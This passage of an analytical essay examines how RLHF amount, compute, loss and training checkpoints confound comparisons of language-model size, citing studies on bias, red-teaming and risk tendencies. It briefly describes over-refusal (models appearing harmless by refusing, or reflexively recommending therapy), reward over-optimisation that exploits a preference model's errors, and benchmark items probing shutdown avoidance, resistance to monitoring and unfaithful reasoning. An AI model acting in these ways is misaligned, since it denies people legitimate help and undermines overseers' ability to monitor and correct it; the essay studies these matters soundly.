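Their second limit comes from the preference data. If there are M comparisons and a fraction p of the responses in them are relevant to any given prompt, the gain can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), however far the model moves. The combined formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation when Aouad and colleagues tested it with preferences from a 70-billion-parameter model. Two models at the same divergence can therefore have gained different amounts if their preference models learned from different amounts of data. However, all the responses in the experiments came from a single 4-billion-parameter model, so the experiments didn't test whether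 the relation changes with the size of the model being trained.

Bai and colleagues found that when the same preference model was used to train and score models of every size, reward rose with KL divergence along roughly parallel lines. If that held generally, a given divergence would correspond to about the same improvement at every size, and KL divergence would be a good common unit of RLHF.

### Steps, divergence or reward

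In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) compared two sizes more directly while studying what happens when RLHF pushes a preference score too far. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter preference model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller preference models on its choices, then trained GPT-3 models against the smaller ones. The true score first rose and then fell, while the score from the smaller preference model kept climbing. This is called over-optimisation, and it happens because the model being trained learns to exploit the smaller preference model's mistakes.

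In one comparison, Gao and colleagues trained language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same preference model. After the same number of steps, the 6-billion-parameter model had moved less in KL divergence. They report this in a footnote and an appendix plot, and don't explain it. The comparison covers only two sizes, but it is direct evidence that the same number of steps can move models of different sizes by different amounts.

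Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, KL divergence from the starting model grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so its square root grows roughly in proportion to the steps. Suppose that after 500 steps this divergence is 16 nats for the small model and 9 for the large one. The square roots are 4 and 3, so the large model would need about 667 steps to catch up. If a behaviour depends on the square root of KL in the same way at both sizes, then at 500 steps the large model has had three-quarters as much RLHF as the small one. For a behaviour that RLHF encourages, an equal-step comparison would then understate the effect of size. Training larger models for longer, as Bai and colleagues did, would shift the estimate in the opposite direction.

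In Gao and colleagues' experiment, matching the models by KL divergence would have worked better than matching them by steps. Both sizes' true scores peaked at almost the same divergence, and the preference model overestimated both by almost the same amount. But the larger model gained less before its peak, which doesn't fit well with Bai and colleagues' parallel lines. Perhaps it gained less because its answers varied less in quality to start with. That would mean a smaller σ in Aouad and colleagues' formula, and so a smaller gain from the same divergence.

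KL has other weaknesses as a unit. It counts every change to the output, including changes unrelated to the reward, and Gao and colleagues point out that a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot. It also adds up over the tokens of a response, so a run with a 128-token limit can accumulate more KL than one with a 32-token limit. Finally, it measures distance from each model's own starting point, so ten nats from a weak starting model may not produce the same change in behaviour as ten nats from a strong one.

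KL divergence is even less reliable for comparing different training methods. A simple alternative to reinforcement learning is to sample n answers and keep the one with the highest preference score. The divergence is then log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only about 6 nats even with 1,000 samples. Reinforcement learning needs far more divergence for a similar gain, and Gao and colleagues conclude that KL shouldn't be used to compare the two. The strength of the KL penalty may also matter. Lambert writes that a stronger penalty reduces over-optimisation at a given divergence but can require more steps to reach it. Gao and colleagues found no such benefit. In their runs the penalty had a similar effect to stopping training early, though they caution that this could depend on their settings.

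*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports very different results at similar KL divergences in Pythia models, a family of open research models. Ordinary RLHF was stable for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and produced only a little divergence. With another method, which rewards varied output, the divergence of the 1- and 6.9-billion-parameter models grew steadily without an immediate collapse, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model was badly over-optimised at similar divergences. Because the middle-sized model was the one that failed, this looks more like sensitivity to settings or chance than a size trend. Still, researchers can't assume that models with the same KL divergence have been through equivalent training.

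The third option is to match models by reward, which RLHF directly increases. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling looked more alike when compared by reward than by KL. But larger models usually start with higher scores, so if a researcher stops each model at the same final score, the larger one gets less RLHF, and perhaps none. Matching by the gain in score avoids this, but a point may be harder to gain from a high starting score than from a low one.

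A preference model's scores are also meaningful only relative to each other. Adding 5 to every score would leave the model's predictions unchanged, so Bai and colleagues subtract each model's average on a fixed set of answers before comparing scores across models. This aligns the zero points but doesn't correct for differences in accuracy. Even a single preference model becomes unreliable at high scores. Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers liked the final assistant less than its score predicted, partly because their conversations differed from the ones used in training.

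Matching models on a single score can also mislead safety tests. Bai and colleagues' preference models reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, and a model can easily look harmless by refusing to answer. Early in the project, their RLHF models had learned to recommend therapy whenever a user sounded unhappy. A small model might reach a given score mostly by refusing, and a large one by giving better answers. They would then refuse at very different rates despite having the same score, and the difference would look like an effect of size.

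I would be wrong to treat any of these as the true amount of RLHF.

 A size trend is more believable if it survives matching by more than one of them.

### Eight sizes and eleven snapshots

Ganguli and colleagues varied both model size and RLHF steps in their study of moral self-correction. Their eight models had 0.81, 1.6, 3.5, 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters. They ran RLHF once for each size, using the same human feedback data, and tested snapshots after 50 steps and every 100 steps from 100 to 1,000, which gave 88 combinations of size and steps. They considered it important to control for the amount of RLHF because earlier research had shown that it can change a model's results on many tests of personality, politics and harm.

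They gave each model three tests of bias, first as plain questions and then with an added instruction to avoid bias. In a third version, the model also wrote out how it might follow the instruction before it answered.

| Test | RLHF steps in the main size plot | Size at which the instruction alone began to matter | Effect of more RLHF steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | 800 | About 22 billion | Less bias, with the largest drop at 175 billion |
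| Winogender (jobs and pronouns) | 50 | 22 billion | No clear effect at any size |
| Law school admissions | 800 | 52 billion | Less discrimination against Black applicants, mainly above 22 billion |

BBQ contains questions that the text doesn't answer, such as whether a grandfather or his grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, so the right answer is that it can't be determined. A bias score of 0 means no lean towards stereotypes, and 1 means that every answer naming a person follows one. Without the instruction, scores stayed near 0 up to 22 billion parameters and then climbed to about 0.20. At 175 billion parameters, the instruction alone cut the score by about 43%, and combining it with written-out reasoning cut the score by about 84%.

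The threshold of 22 billion parameters is harder to interpret because the smaller models had almost no measured bias for an instruction to correct. The smaller models were also less accurate on these questions, so they probably named people often but without favouring the stereotype. Even if a small model could correct itself, this test would not have revealed it.

Winogender doesn't have that problem, because every model had something to correct. It measures the correlation between how often a model uses female pronouns for an occupation and the share of women who work in it. Without instructions, the correlation was about 0.6 at every size. The instruction lowered it only in models with 22 billion parameters or more. This is the best evidence for the threshold, and the number of RLHF steps made no clear difference to it.

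Ganguli and colleagues suspect that the task was easy enough for models to reach their ceiling after very little RLHF. They also found that longer training made the measurement noisier. After 300 steps, the 175-billion-parameter model gave almost no probability to female pronouns for any occupation, which left little variation for measuring a correlation. The "no clear effect" result is therefore partly due to the test working less well on heavily trained models.

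Results on the admissions test depend most on RLHF. In this test, a law professor asks the model whether to admit a student, and the researchers change only the student's race. In the plot at 800 steps, the threshold is 52 billion parameters, not 22 billion. Smaller models treated Black and white students about equally, with or without the instruction. The 52-billion-parameter model was about 15 percentage points less likely to admit Black students than white students without the instruction, and about 5 points more likely with it.

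The result also depended on the number of RLHF steps. After 50 steps, the 175-billion-parameter model was about 15 points less likely to admit Black students, with or without the instruction. With the instruction, it reached equal treatment at about 600 steps and favoured Black students by 10 points by 1,000 steps. When it also wrote out its reasoning, it reached equal treatment at about 200 steps. If Ganguli and colleagues had plotted this result against model size at 50 steps, as they did for Winogender, the instruction alone would have appeared to have very little effect even in their largest model.

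"The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models" says in its introduction that self-correction takes more than 22 billion parameters "and a sufficient amount of RLHF training". Its abstract says that the ability emerges at 22 billion parameters and typically improves with size and RLHF. The introduction's claim fits the admissions results better.

### What the grid settles

Crossing model size with RLHF steps rules out the explanation that Bai and colleagues gave for their gender-bias trend. Every model in each main plot had the same number of steps, so the larger ones didn't do better just because they had longer runs. The full grid also shows where a conclusion depends on the step count, which a single plot against model size can't show.

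Extra steps may have mattered most in the largest models because each step moved them further, or because they responded more strongly to the same movement. Ganguli and colleagues don't report KL divergence by size, so we can't tell which. If Gao and colleagues' footnote applies here, the largest models had moved less than the smaller ones by step 800, which makes their strong response more striking. The difference may also arise because small models scored close to zero on BBQ and the admissions test whatever their training, so RLHF had little bias to remove.

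With only one RLHF run per size, we can't distinguish an effect of size from chance differences between runs. The eleven snapshots from each run are not independent trials. Using the same feedback data for every size was sensible, but if large models wrote most of the answers, as in Bai and colleagues' dataset, the data still suited some sizes better than others.

Ganguli and colleagues also don't say how many tokens any of the eight models was pretrained on. The family trained on 400 billion tokens includes models with 810 million, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, but none with 1.6, 3.5, 6.4, 22 or 175 billion. Even the models of matching size may not be the same ones, because Anthropic has a second family trained on more tokens.

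If the 22-billion-parameter model was trained on more text than the 13-billion-parameter one, the extra text could account for some of the difference between them at the threshold.

### Three sizes under attack

An earlier Anthropic study found a size trend under one kind of training and not under others. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 crowdworkers to try to make models say harmful things. They tested 2.7-, 13- and 52-billion-parameter models in four versions:

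- a plain language model with one example conversation in its prompt;
- the same model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour;
- a version that wrote 16 answers and showed the attacker the two that a preference model rated least harmful, known as rejection sampling;
- a model trained with RLHF.

The crowdworkers made 38,961 attacks without knowing which model they were facing. Most of the twelve combinations received between about 1,100 and 3,100 attacks. The 52-billion-parameter model with 14 examples received 17,739, because the researchers used those conversations to train the preference models.

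Each conversation's score was the harmlessness score of the model's worst reply. This score improved clearly with size for the RLHF models but stayed roughly flat for the other three versions. The effect of size therefore depended on training, and someone studying only the plain models would have concluded that size makes no difference to how easily people can provoke harmful replies.

Rejection sampling is a useful comparison because the amount applied hardly depends on model size. Choosing two answers out of 16 can make any answer at most eight times as likely, so the KL divergence is at most log 8, or about 2.1 nats, for every model. RLHF has no such limit. The study used models from Bai and colleagues' project, where larger models generally had longer RLHF, so some of the improvement with size may come from longer training. RLHF and rejection sampling scored about the same at 52 billion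 parameters, but the smaller RLHF models scored worse than rejection sampling.

The preference models are another possible cause. Ganguli and colleagues matched their size to that of the language model, so the 2.7-billion-parameter model learned from a 2.7-billion-parameter preference model. Rejection sampling also used matched preference models and showed no size trend, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out. Gao and colleagues found that small preference models fail sooner as optimisation goes on, and choosing among 16 answers may be too little optimisation to make them fail.

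The trend also depends on how the conversations are scored. The crowdworkers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and those ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version. The harmlessness score comes from a preference model, and RLHF trains models to do well on that kind of score, so it could overstate how harmless the RLHF models are. But the human ratings were noisy, which could hide a real trend. When other workers reviewed a sample of conversations, agreement on the five-point scale was only 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement.

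Ganguli and colleagues note that they could have paired a 2.7-billion-parameter language model with a 52-billion-parameter preference model. They kept the sizes matched to study scale more systematically, so in their RLHF results a larger language model also has a larger preference model. Training language models of all three sizes against the largest preference model, and comparing them at several divergences as well as at the end of training, would show how much of the trend comes from the size of the language model.

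## What changes when models are compared at equal compute or equal loss?

Even when RLHF is controlled, comparing models of different sizes at equal training tokens does not isolate the effect of size, because the larger models also use more pretraining compute and reach a lower loss. Researchers can hold either compute or loss constant instead.

### Three uses of training compute

The simplest way to use compute is to plot behaviour against it instead of against parameter count. If all the models in a family were trained on the same number of tokens, as Anthropic's were, this only changes the values on the horizontal axis and doesn't separate the effect of model size from that of training tokens.

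Putting several families on one compute axis can mislead, because the same compute can train a small model on a lot of text or a large one on little. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained both kinds. One of their models has 300 million parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens, another has 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion, and each took 9 × 10²⁰ operations. The formula that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted predicts a loss about 0.14 nats higher for the smaller model, six times the gap between 13 and 22 billion parameters in the moral self-correction example. This estimate is rough because the formula was fitted to a different corpus. The two models have the same position on a compute axis, so their position would not explain why they behave differently.

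Comparing models by compute alone can even get the direction of the trend wrong. Du and colleagues point to LLaMA-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, which can beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with subjects from law to mathematics. LLaMA-13B was trained with less compute, but on more tokens and better-filtered text. A plot of just these two models would show ability falling as compute rises.

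An equal-compute comparison, in which a larger model gets less text, does more than relabel. Suppose a behaviour y depends on both parameters and text:

y = a + b log N + d log D.

With C fixed, log D = log(C/6) − log N, which gives

y = a + d log(C/6) + (b − d) log N.

At equal compute, the slope is the effect of parameters, b, minus the effect of text, d. In the invented refusal table, after short RLHF, that is 5 − 10 = −5 points, matching the drop from 20% to 15%. A flat line means that ten times the parameters and ten times the text have the same effect, so size may still matter. If the two effects don't interact, a researcher can find d by measuring b in an equal-token comparison and subtracting the slope from it.

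Researchers can also train models of several sizes at each compute budget, keep the best one at each, and compare these models across budgets. If N and D both grow with the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues advise, the slope against log C is (b + d)/2. This method keeps models with a poor balance of parameters and training tokens out of the trend, but it confounds the effects of the two.

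### 255 models and five kinds of risk

In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) applied this last method to safety questions. They trained 255 models at seven compute budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, with 85 on each of three corpora. CommonPile contains only permissively licensed text, DCLM Baseline is filtered web text, and Nemotron-CC mixes web text with machine-written paraphrases.

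The questions come from 154 datasets that Perez and colleagues at Anthropic generated with a language model and published in 2022. Each dataset covers one narrow tendency, such as wanting to avoid shutdown. Held and colleagues sorted 28 of these tendencies into five groups and measured the average probability that a model assigned to the answer matching the risky tendency. The table shows the change in that probability, in percentage points, for each tenfold increase in compute.

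| Risk group | Example of a tendency | CommonPile | DCLM Baseline | Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Accepting deception of a user to help them | 0.00 | −0.06 | +0.02 |
| Incorrigibility | Wanting no human monitoring | −0.03 | −0.29 | −0.39 |
| Self-improvement | Wanting more capabilities | Positive | Positive | Positive |
| Influence | Wanting a large following | Positive | Positive | Positive |
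| Self-replication | Wanting to build AIs with the same goals | Positive | Positive | Positive |

Held and colleagues give figures only for scheming and incorrigibility. They conclude that more compute makes models more likely to endorse statements about capability and influence, but that adversarial tendencies don't emerge from pretraining by default.

They also express each group's score as a ratio to the self-improvement score and fit that ratio as a power of compute:

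ratio = γ × C^Δβ.

Here γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ determines whether it widens or narrows. In this form, scheming and incorrigibility fall behind on all three corpora. The ratios can exaggerate the differences, though. If incorrigibility is at 49% and self-improvement at 53%, the relative gap is about 7.5%, but the absolute gap is only 4 percentage points.

The design's best check for confounding is its use of three corpora. The incorrigibility slope is thirteen times as steep on Nemotron-CC as on CommonPile, so a group using the same architecture and budgets would have reported a decline if it had trained only on Nemotron-CC, and no trend if it had trained only on CommonPile.

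Still, these effects are tiny. The steepest slope in the table is a fall of about 0.8 points over the whole hundredfold range of compute. The plotted scores all lie between roughly 49% and 53%, and a model choosing at random between two answers would average 50%.

The models are also very small. At 20 tokens per parameter, 10²⁰ operations are enough to train a model of about 900 million parameters, far below the 22 billion at which Ganguli and colleagues saw moral self-correction. Du and colleagues trained 28 models of up to 6 billion parameters, each with more compute than this, and all scored close to chance on MMLU. If those models couldn't answer exam questions, it is doubtful that Held and colleagues' models understood questions about oversight well enough for their answers to reveal a tendency.

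These models also had no RLHF, and the test measures which statements a model endorses, which may differ from what it does when it can act. The grouping matters too: "Desire for acquiring power" counts as influence, but acquiring it discreetly counts as scheming, and wanting to grow more intelligent against the creators' wishes counts as self-improvement. Moving the last item to incorrigibility might blur the split between capable and adversarial.

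The risk trends follow the best model at each compute budget, so they don't separate the effect of model size from that of the amount of training text. Held and colleagues released all their models, about a dozen per budget on each corpus. Someone could therefore compare sizes at equal compute on the same risk questions without training new models.

### Varieties of English

Held and colleagues did vary size and text separately in another experiment, which tested how well models predict written English from different countries. They used the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words per country, and scored each variety relative to US English.

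With each tenfold increase in compute along the compute-optimal path, the gap narrowed by 0.3% to 0.5% for Canadian English and hardly changed for Singapore. It widened by 0.3% to 0.8% for Nigeria and by 0.5% to 0.9% for Sri Lanka. Countries with more English speakers online generally did better as compute grew, with a correlation of at least 0.82 on every corpus.

When the researchers increased model size with the token budget fixed, the gaps shifted similarly. When they kept the model at 40 million parameters and trained it on more text, predictions improved for every country but the gaps stayed almost constant. They concluded that model size causes the shifts and that the amount of text has little effect on them.

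Their paper gives two different token budgets for the size experiment, 10 billion in the text and about 500 million in the caption. A billion-parameter model would have 10 tokens per parameter under the first budget and about half a token under the second. The larger figure fits the rest of the study better. The plot covers models from around 100 million to a billion parameters, and training the smallest on 500 million tokens would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than the study's smallest compute budget.

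The token experiment is also limited because it used only one, very small model. At 10 billion tokens, it had already trained on 250 tokens per parameter. Held and colleagues warn in an appendix that their small models with large token budgets are probably poorly tuned. Perhaps a model that small lacks the capacity to learn the rarer varieties however much text it gets, and a billion-parameter model would respond differently to more text.

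If the result holds for larger models, it counts against the idea that only loss matters. By the refitted formula, going from 100 million to 1 billion parameters lowers the loss by about 0.44 nats, and going from 10 billion to 100 billion tokens lowers it by about 0.26. If the gaps depended only on overall loss, the extra text should have shifted them more than half as much as the extra parameters did, but it barely shifted them.

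### What an equal-loss comparison leaves out

If a finished small model and an earlier checkpoint of a large one have equal loss, any remaining difference in behaviour can't be due to loss.

But size works partly by lowering the loss, so this comparison removes part of the effect of size along with the confound. Suppose that, with logarithms to base 10,

L = L₀ − p log N − q log D

y = a − gL + h log N

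where g is the change in behaviour for each nat of improvement in loss, and h is whatever size does apart from loss. At equal tokens, ten times the parameters changes y by gp + h. At equal loss, the first term disappears.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a tenfold increase in size lowers the loss by 0.2 nats, each nat of reduction raises the refusal rate by 40 points, and size directly adds another 2 points. The equal-token comparison then gives a difference of 10 points, and the equal-loss comparison gives 2. Someone who read the 2 points as "the effect of size" would badly underestimate how differently the two finished models behave.

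The equal-loss figure isn't a pure effect of size either, because the larger model has trained on less text. If text also affects the behaviour directly, at a rate of k per tenfold increase, the comparison measures h − kp/q. For example, if models pick up a behaviour from a few rare documents, the larger model might learn more from each document but have seen fewer of them, and the two effects could cancel. So if only loss matters, we would expect no difference at equal loss, but finding no difference doesn't prove that only loss matters.

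### Does behaviour follow loss?

There is good evidence that models with equal loss perform alike on ordinary ability tests. In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues compared checkpoints of Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. At a given perplexity, models of every size were improving on a similar set of tokens. Perplexity also predicted performance on 74 multiple-choice tasks regardless of size.

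One of their findings shows how an effect of loss can be mistaken for an effect of model size. Early in training, every model raised the probability of fluent sentences with false content. The small models stayed at that stage, while the larger ones eventually learned to give such sentences lower probability. Someone who tested just the finished models would find the flaw only in the small ones, even though the large models had gone through the same stage before reaching a lower loss.

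Du and colleagues tested the idea more directly. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and tested each one on twelve benchmarks covering knowledge, reading, common sense and mathematics. When they plotted scores against loss, the three sizes fell on the same curve. The rank correlation between loss and score ranged from −0.996 on trivia questions to −0.80 on MMLU.

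Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a training run, so checkpoints from the middle differ from finished models in their learning rate. Du and colleagues avoided this difference by training each of the 28 smaller models from scratch for its own budget of between 33 and 500 billion tokens. Finished models with the same loss again had about the same scores.

This could have turned out differently. Du and colleagues explain that pretraining loss is an average over all kinds of documents, and a test question may resemble few of them. On unfamiliar material, performance can depend on how well a model generalises, which might vary with size. That could explain the result for varieties of English, some of which are probably rare in the training text.

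Du and colleagues also found an exception in LLaMA results that they extracted from published graphs. Most points for the four model sizes lay on one curve, but the 65-billion-parameter model did worse than smaller models with the same loss early in training, while its loss was above 1.8. They suspect that LLaMA's developers had smoothed the published curves, which would distort the early points most, but they had no checkpoints to test this.

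A strong correlation between loss and scores doesn't rule out a small effect of model size. Scores improved so much as loss fell that the curves would look nearly identical even if large models were consistently a point or two better at the same loss. A two-point difference may not matter on a trivia test, but it might be the effect a safety study is designed to detect. None of the twelve tests measures refusals, bias or deception.

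### Thresholds in loss

On four of the harder tests, including MMLU and a set of mathematical word problems, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then climbed. Du and colleagues therefore propose defining an emergent ability as one that models have only when their loss is below some threshold. Model size is a poor way to state such a threshold, as their own 6-billion-parameter models show. The one trained on 250 billion tokens still scored near chance on MMLU, while the one trained on 3 trillion had a loss well within the range where scores improve.

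We can estimate how far the parameter-count threshold would move if we assume that a dangerous behaviour appears at a loss of 2.2. This loss is on the scale of Besiroglu and colleagues' formula, which differs from Du's.

| Training tokens | Parameters needed to reach a loss of 2.2 |
|---|---|
| 100 billion | 6.6 billion |
| 400 billion | 2.4 billion |
| 3 trillion | 1.3 billion |

With fewer than about 16 billion training tokens, a model of any size would fail to reach the table's loss threshold. That threshold is the same throughout the table, but three studies with different token budgets would report three different size thresholds.

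Researchers disagree about whether the sudden rise at a loss of 2.2 is real. Some think that such jumps come from scoring answers as right or wrong. Du and colleagues still found the same turning point when they used the probability of the correct answer instead. But when Held and colleagues changed the format of MMLU so that the model had to give probability to the full text of an answer, not just its letter, the loss on correct answers fell smoothly as compute grew.

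I don't think these results conflict.

Du and colleagues point out, about earlier work, that a model can give more probability to both correct and wrong answers simply because it has become better at predicting that kind of text. The model would then improve smoothly on Held's measure while still being unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. That ability is usually what matters for a safety threshold.

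### Loss on which text?

The result of an equal-loss comparison can depend on which text is used to measure the loss. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed models that Gadre and colleagues had trained on either C4 or RedPajama, two web-based corpora, and compared their performance on a test of conversational question answering. At a given loss, the RedPajama models looked better when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models looked better when it was measured on computer code.

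Lourie and colleagues also found that only 18 of 46 tasks (39%) improved predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied erratically or showed no trend. This is a serious problem for forecasting large models' performance from small ones, but it matters less for equal-loss comparisons, because a score that rises and then falls as loss improves can still be the same for any two models with equal loss. They note that models of different sizes with the same loss tend to perform alike. The erratic tasks cause the most difficulty for equal-loss comparisons, because noise could hide an effect of size or be mistaken for one.

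Some of the irregular trends came from the experimental setup. On a test of yes-or-no reading questions, one set of models showed no trend because their losses were too close together, while a set with a wider range of losses did show one. A safety study that compares two model sizes at a single matched loss has no range of losses, so it should compare them at several matched losses.

Training text seems to matter much more than architecture. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compared Llama models with Mamba models, which process text quite differently, and found that they performed similarly on other tests when trained on the same data. The relation between training loss and test performance changed mainly with the data. Equal loss is therefore a reasonable basis for comparing model sizes within a family trained on the same corpus, but a weak basis for comparing different families.

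Loss per token may not be comparable between model families, because a model with longer tokens has to predict more text per token. Dividing the total loss by the number of bytes of text corrects for this. A loss of 2 nats on four-byte tokens and a loss of 2.5 nats on five-byte tokens are both about 0.72 bits per byte. Held and colleagues used bits per byte for their English texts.

### Equal loss before different post-training

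In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 base models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured them all on one fixed set of its own code, so its models can be compared with one another. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use loss to compare models across companies and inform shared safety standards, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026).

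Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied the following month in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He wrote that loss is good for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

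Du and colleagues tested models straight after pretraining and found that models with equal loss had equal ability. GPT-4o and o3 show that equal pretraining loss does little to guarantee equal ability after further training. A safety study that matches two model sizes on pretraining loss but then gives them different RLHF controls only for their pretraining.

### Is there anything left for size to explain?

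In 2023, commenters under a post about research on faithful reasoning disagreed over whether equal-loss comparisons are worth making. The research tested whether models rely on the reasoning they write out before answering, by giving a model only part of its reasoning and seeing whether its answer changed. Larger models changed their answers less often, so by this measure their reasoning was less faithful.

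A reader suspected a confound because large models more often get the answer right without any reasoning, so removing some of the reasoning doesn't change their answer. One of the researchers agreed and added that the measure gets noisier as performance improves. The researcher saw this mainly as a reason to use different tasks or measures to study model size.

Another commenter proposed comparing checkpoints of different sizes at the same loss, to separate the effect of scale from the effect of performance. The respondent doubted this would achieve much, arguing that in nearly every safety discussion "scale" is only shorthand for the lowest loss a developer can realistically reach, and that nobody cares about parameter count for its own sake.

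The case against comparing models at equal loss is good when the aim is to predict the next generation, because the comparison removes the part of scale's effect that works through loss, and that part makes up most of the forecast. For example, if large models stop relying on their written reasoning because they no longer need it, anyone who monitors that reasoning still has a problem.

Whether faithfulness depends on loss or on model size matters more when small models train for a long time. If it depends on loss, a small model trained on enough text will become as unfaithful as a large one. The answer also determines whether a laboratory can use a small, heavily trained model as a cheaper substitute for a large one in safety research. An equal-loss comparison can distinguish these two possibilities, unlike an equal-token comparison.

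For the faithfulness test, though, it is probably better to match models on their accuracy without reasoning than on pretraining loss. The suspected confound is how often a model can answer the test's questions without reasoning, and two models with equal loss may differ in that.

### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

The same confound affects many standard safety benchmarks. One large analysis scored dozens of open models on general ability and found that about half of the safety benchmarks it checked were highly correlated with that score.

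| Relation to general capability | What the benchmarks measure |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Alignment with human preferences, truthfulness, resistance to fixed adversarial inputs |
| Relatively weak | Bias, resistance to attacks that adapt to the model, some measures of calibration |
| Negative | Avoiding sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), lacking knowledge useful for weapons |

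For base models, the capability score had a 96% correlation with training compute. Safety benchmarks that correlate strongly with this score will therefore almost certainly improve with model size, but the improvement will mostly reflect general ability. Comparing base models at equal loss should flatten much of that trend. If it doesn't, something other than general ability must be involved.

A weak correlation doesn't rule out an effect of size. Bias correlates only weakly with capability, but Ganguli and colleagues found that their largest models were the most biased on BBQ without instructions and improved the most with them. Averaging over models with different instructions and different RLHF could easily make those two trends cancel. Truthfulness followed capability less closely among weaker models, so a benchmark that looks independent of capability today may become correlated with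 it as models improve.

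## What can checkpoints saved during training show?

Comparing model sizes at equal compute or equal loss requires models of several sizes, each trained on several amounts of text. Training every combination separately takes a lot of compute. Using saved checkpoints takes less, because a single training run of 300 billion tokens can also supply models trained on fewer tokens.

### One run, many token budgets

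EleutherAI, an open research group, built the Pythia models for this kind of study. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on about 300 billion tokens from one corpus, in the same order and with the same batch size. The team saved each model before training, ten times in the first 512 steps, and then every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens. That gives 154 checkpoints per model and 1,232 combinations of size and token budget. Training a separate model of the same size for each of the 143 evenly spaced budgets would take 72 times the compute of the single run.

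With this grid, researchers can compare models at equal token counts, equal compute or equal loss without any new training. For example, the 1-billion-parameter model at 300 billion tokens has used the same training compute as the 12-billion-parameter model at about 25 billion. Researchers can also fit a regression to the whole grid.

An experiment by Biderman and colleagues shows how much a trend with model size can depend on the checkpoint. They asked the models multiplication questions, with four worked examples in the prompt, and checked whether accuracy was higher for numbers that appear often in the training text. The table gives the accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the most common tenth of numbers and the rarest tenth.

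| Parameters | After 27 billion tokens | After 136 billion | After 300 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.8 | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| 1 billion | 7.8 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| 2.8 billion | 12.6 | 34.4 | 66.0 |
| 12 billion | 13.2 | 47.0 | 75.6 |

The finished models show a jump between 1 and 2.8 billion parameters, but at 27 billion tokens there is hardly any jump. Someone who tested only the finished models might therefore report a size threshold there. Training beyond 27 billion tokens added 5 points to the gap in the 1-billion-parameter model and 62 points in the 12-billion-parameter model, so model size and the amount of training text interact strongly. This is partly because the small models rarely answered correctly, which leaves little room for a gap.

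Researchers can also go back to a checkpoint and repeat the rest of training with one thing changed. Biderman and colleagues retrained models of four sizes from checkpoints 21 billion tokens before the end of training, replacing masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones. On a test that links pronouns to occupations, stereotyped answers became less common at every size. The 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite.

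Every Pythia model processed the text in one fixed order, so a later checkpoint differs from an earlier one both in how much text it has processed and in which text came last. The pronoun experiment shows that the last 7% of training can change a bias score, so a difference in scores between checkpoints may not come from the amount of text alone. Order seems to matter less for memorisation, because the passages that the 12-billion-parameter model could recite were spread evenly through its training text.

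Like Ganguli and colleagues' RLHF snapshots, the 154 checkpoints from a run are not independent trials. Each model size also has only one run on each version of the corpus. Biderman and colleagues estimated that training each model 25 times would cost about $10 million.

### Eleven tasks at fifteen checkpoints

McKenzie and colleagues, who ran the Inverse Scaling Prize contest, produced a similar grid for undesirable behaviour. They tested Anthropic's language models without RLHF on the eleven winning tasks. The models came in the seven sizes described earlier, plus one with 1.6 million parameters. Each size had 15 checkpoints, starting at 34 million training tokens and roughly doubling each time up to 275 billion, with the last at 400 billion.

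| Task | What the model has to do | Performance as training went on |
|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds, not its outcome | Worse at every size |
| NeQA | Answer questions containing "not" | Worse at every size |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break an alternating pattern when told to | Worse at every size |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures, not decimal places | Worse in large models |
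| Into the Unknown | Pick the fact that would help explain a story | Flat in the smallest models, some improvement at middle sizes, worse in the largest |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning for a symbol, such as π = 462 | Better in small models; better, then worse in large ones |
| Memo Trap | End a famous saying with a different word | Better in small models; better, then worse in large ones |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after misleading examples | Better in small models; better, then worse in large ones |
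| Prompt Injection | Ignore an instruction hidden in the text | Better in small models; better, then worse in large ones |
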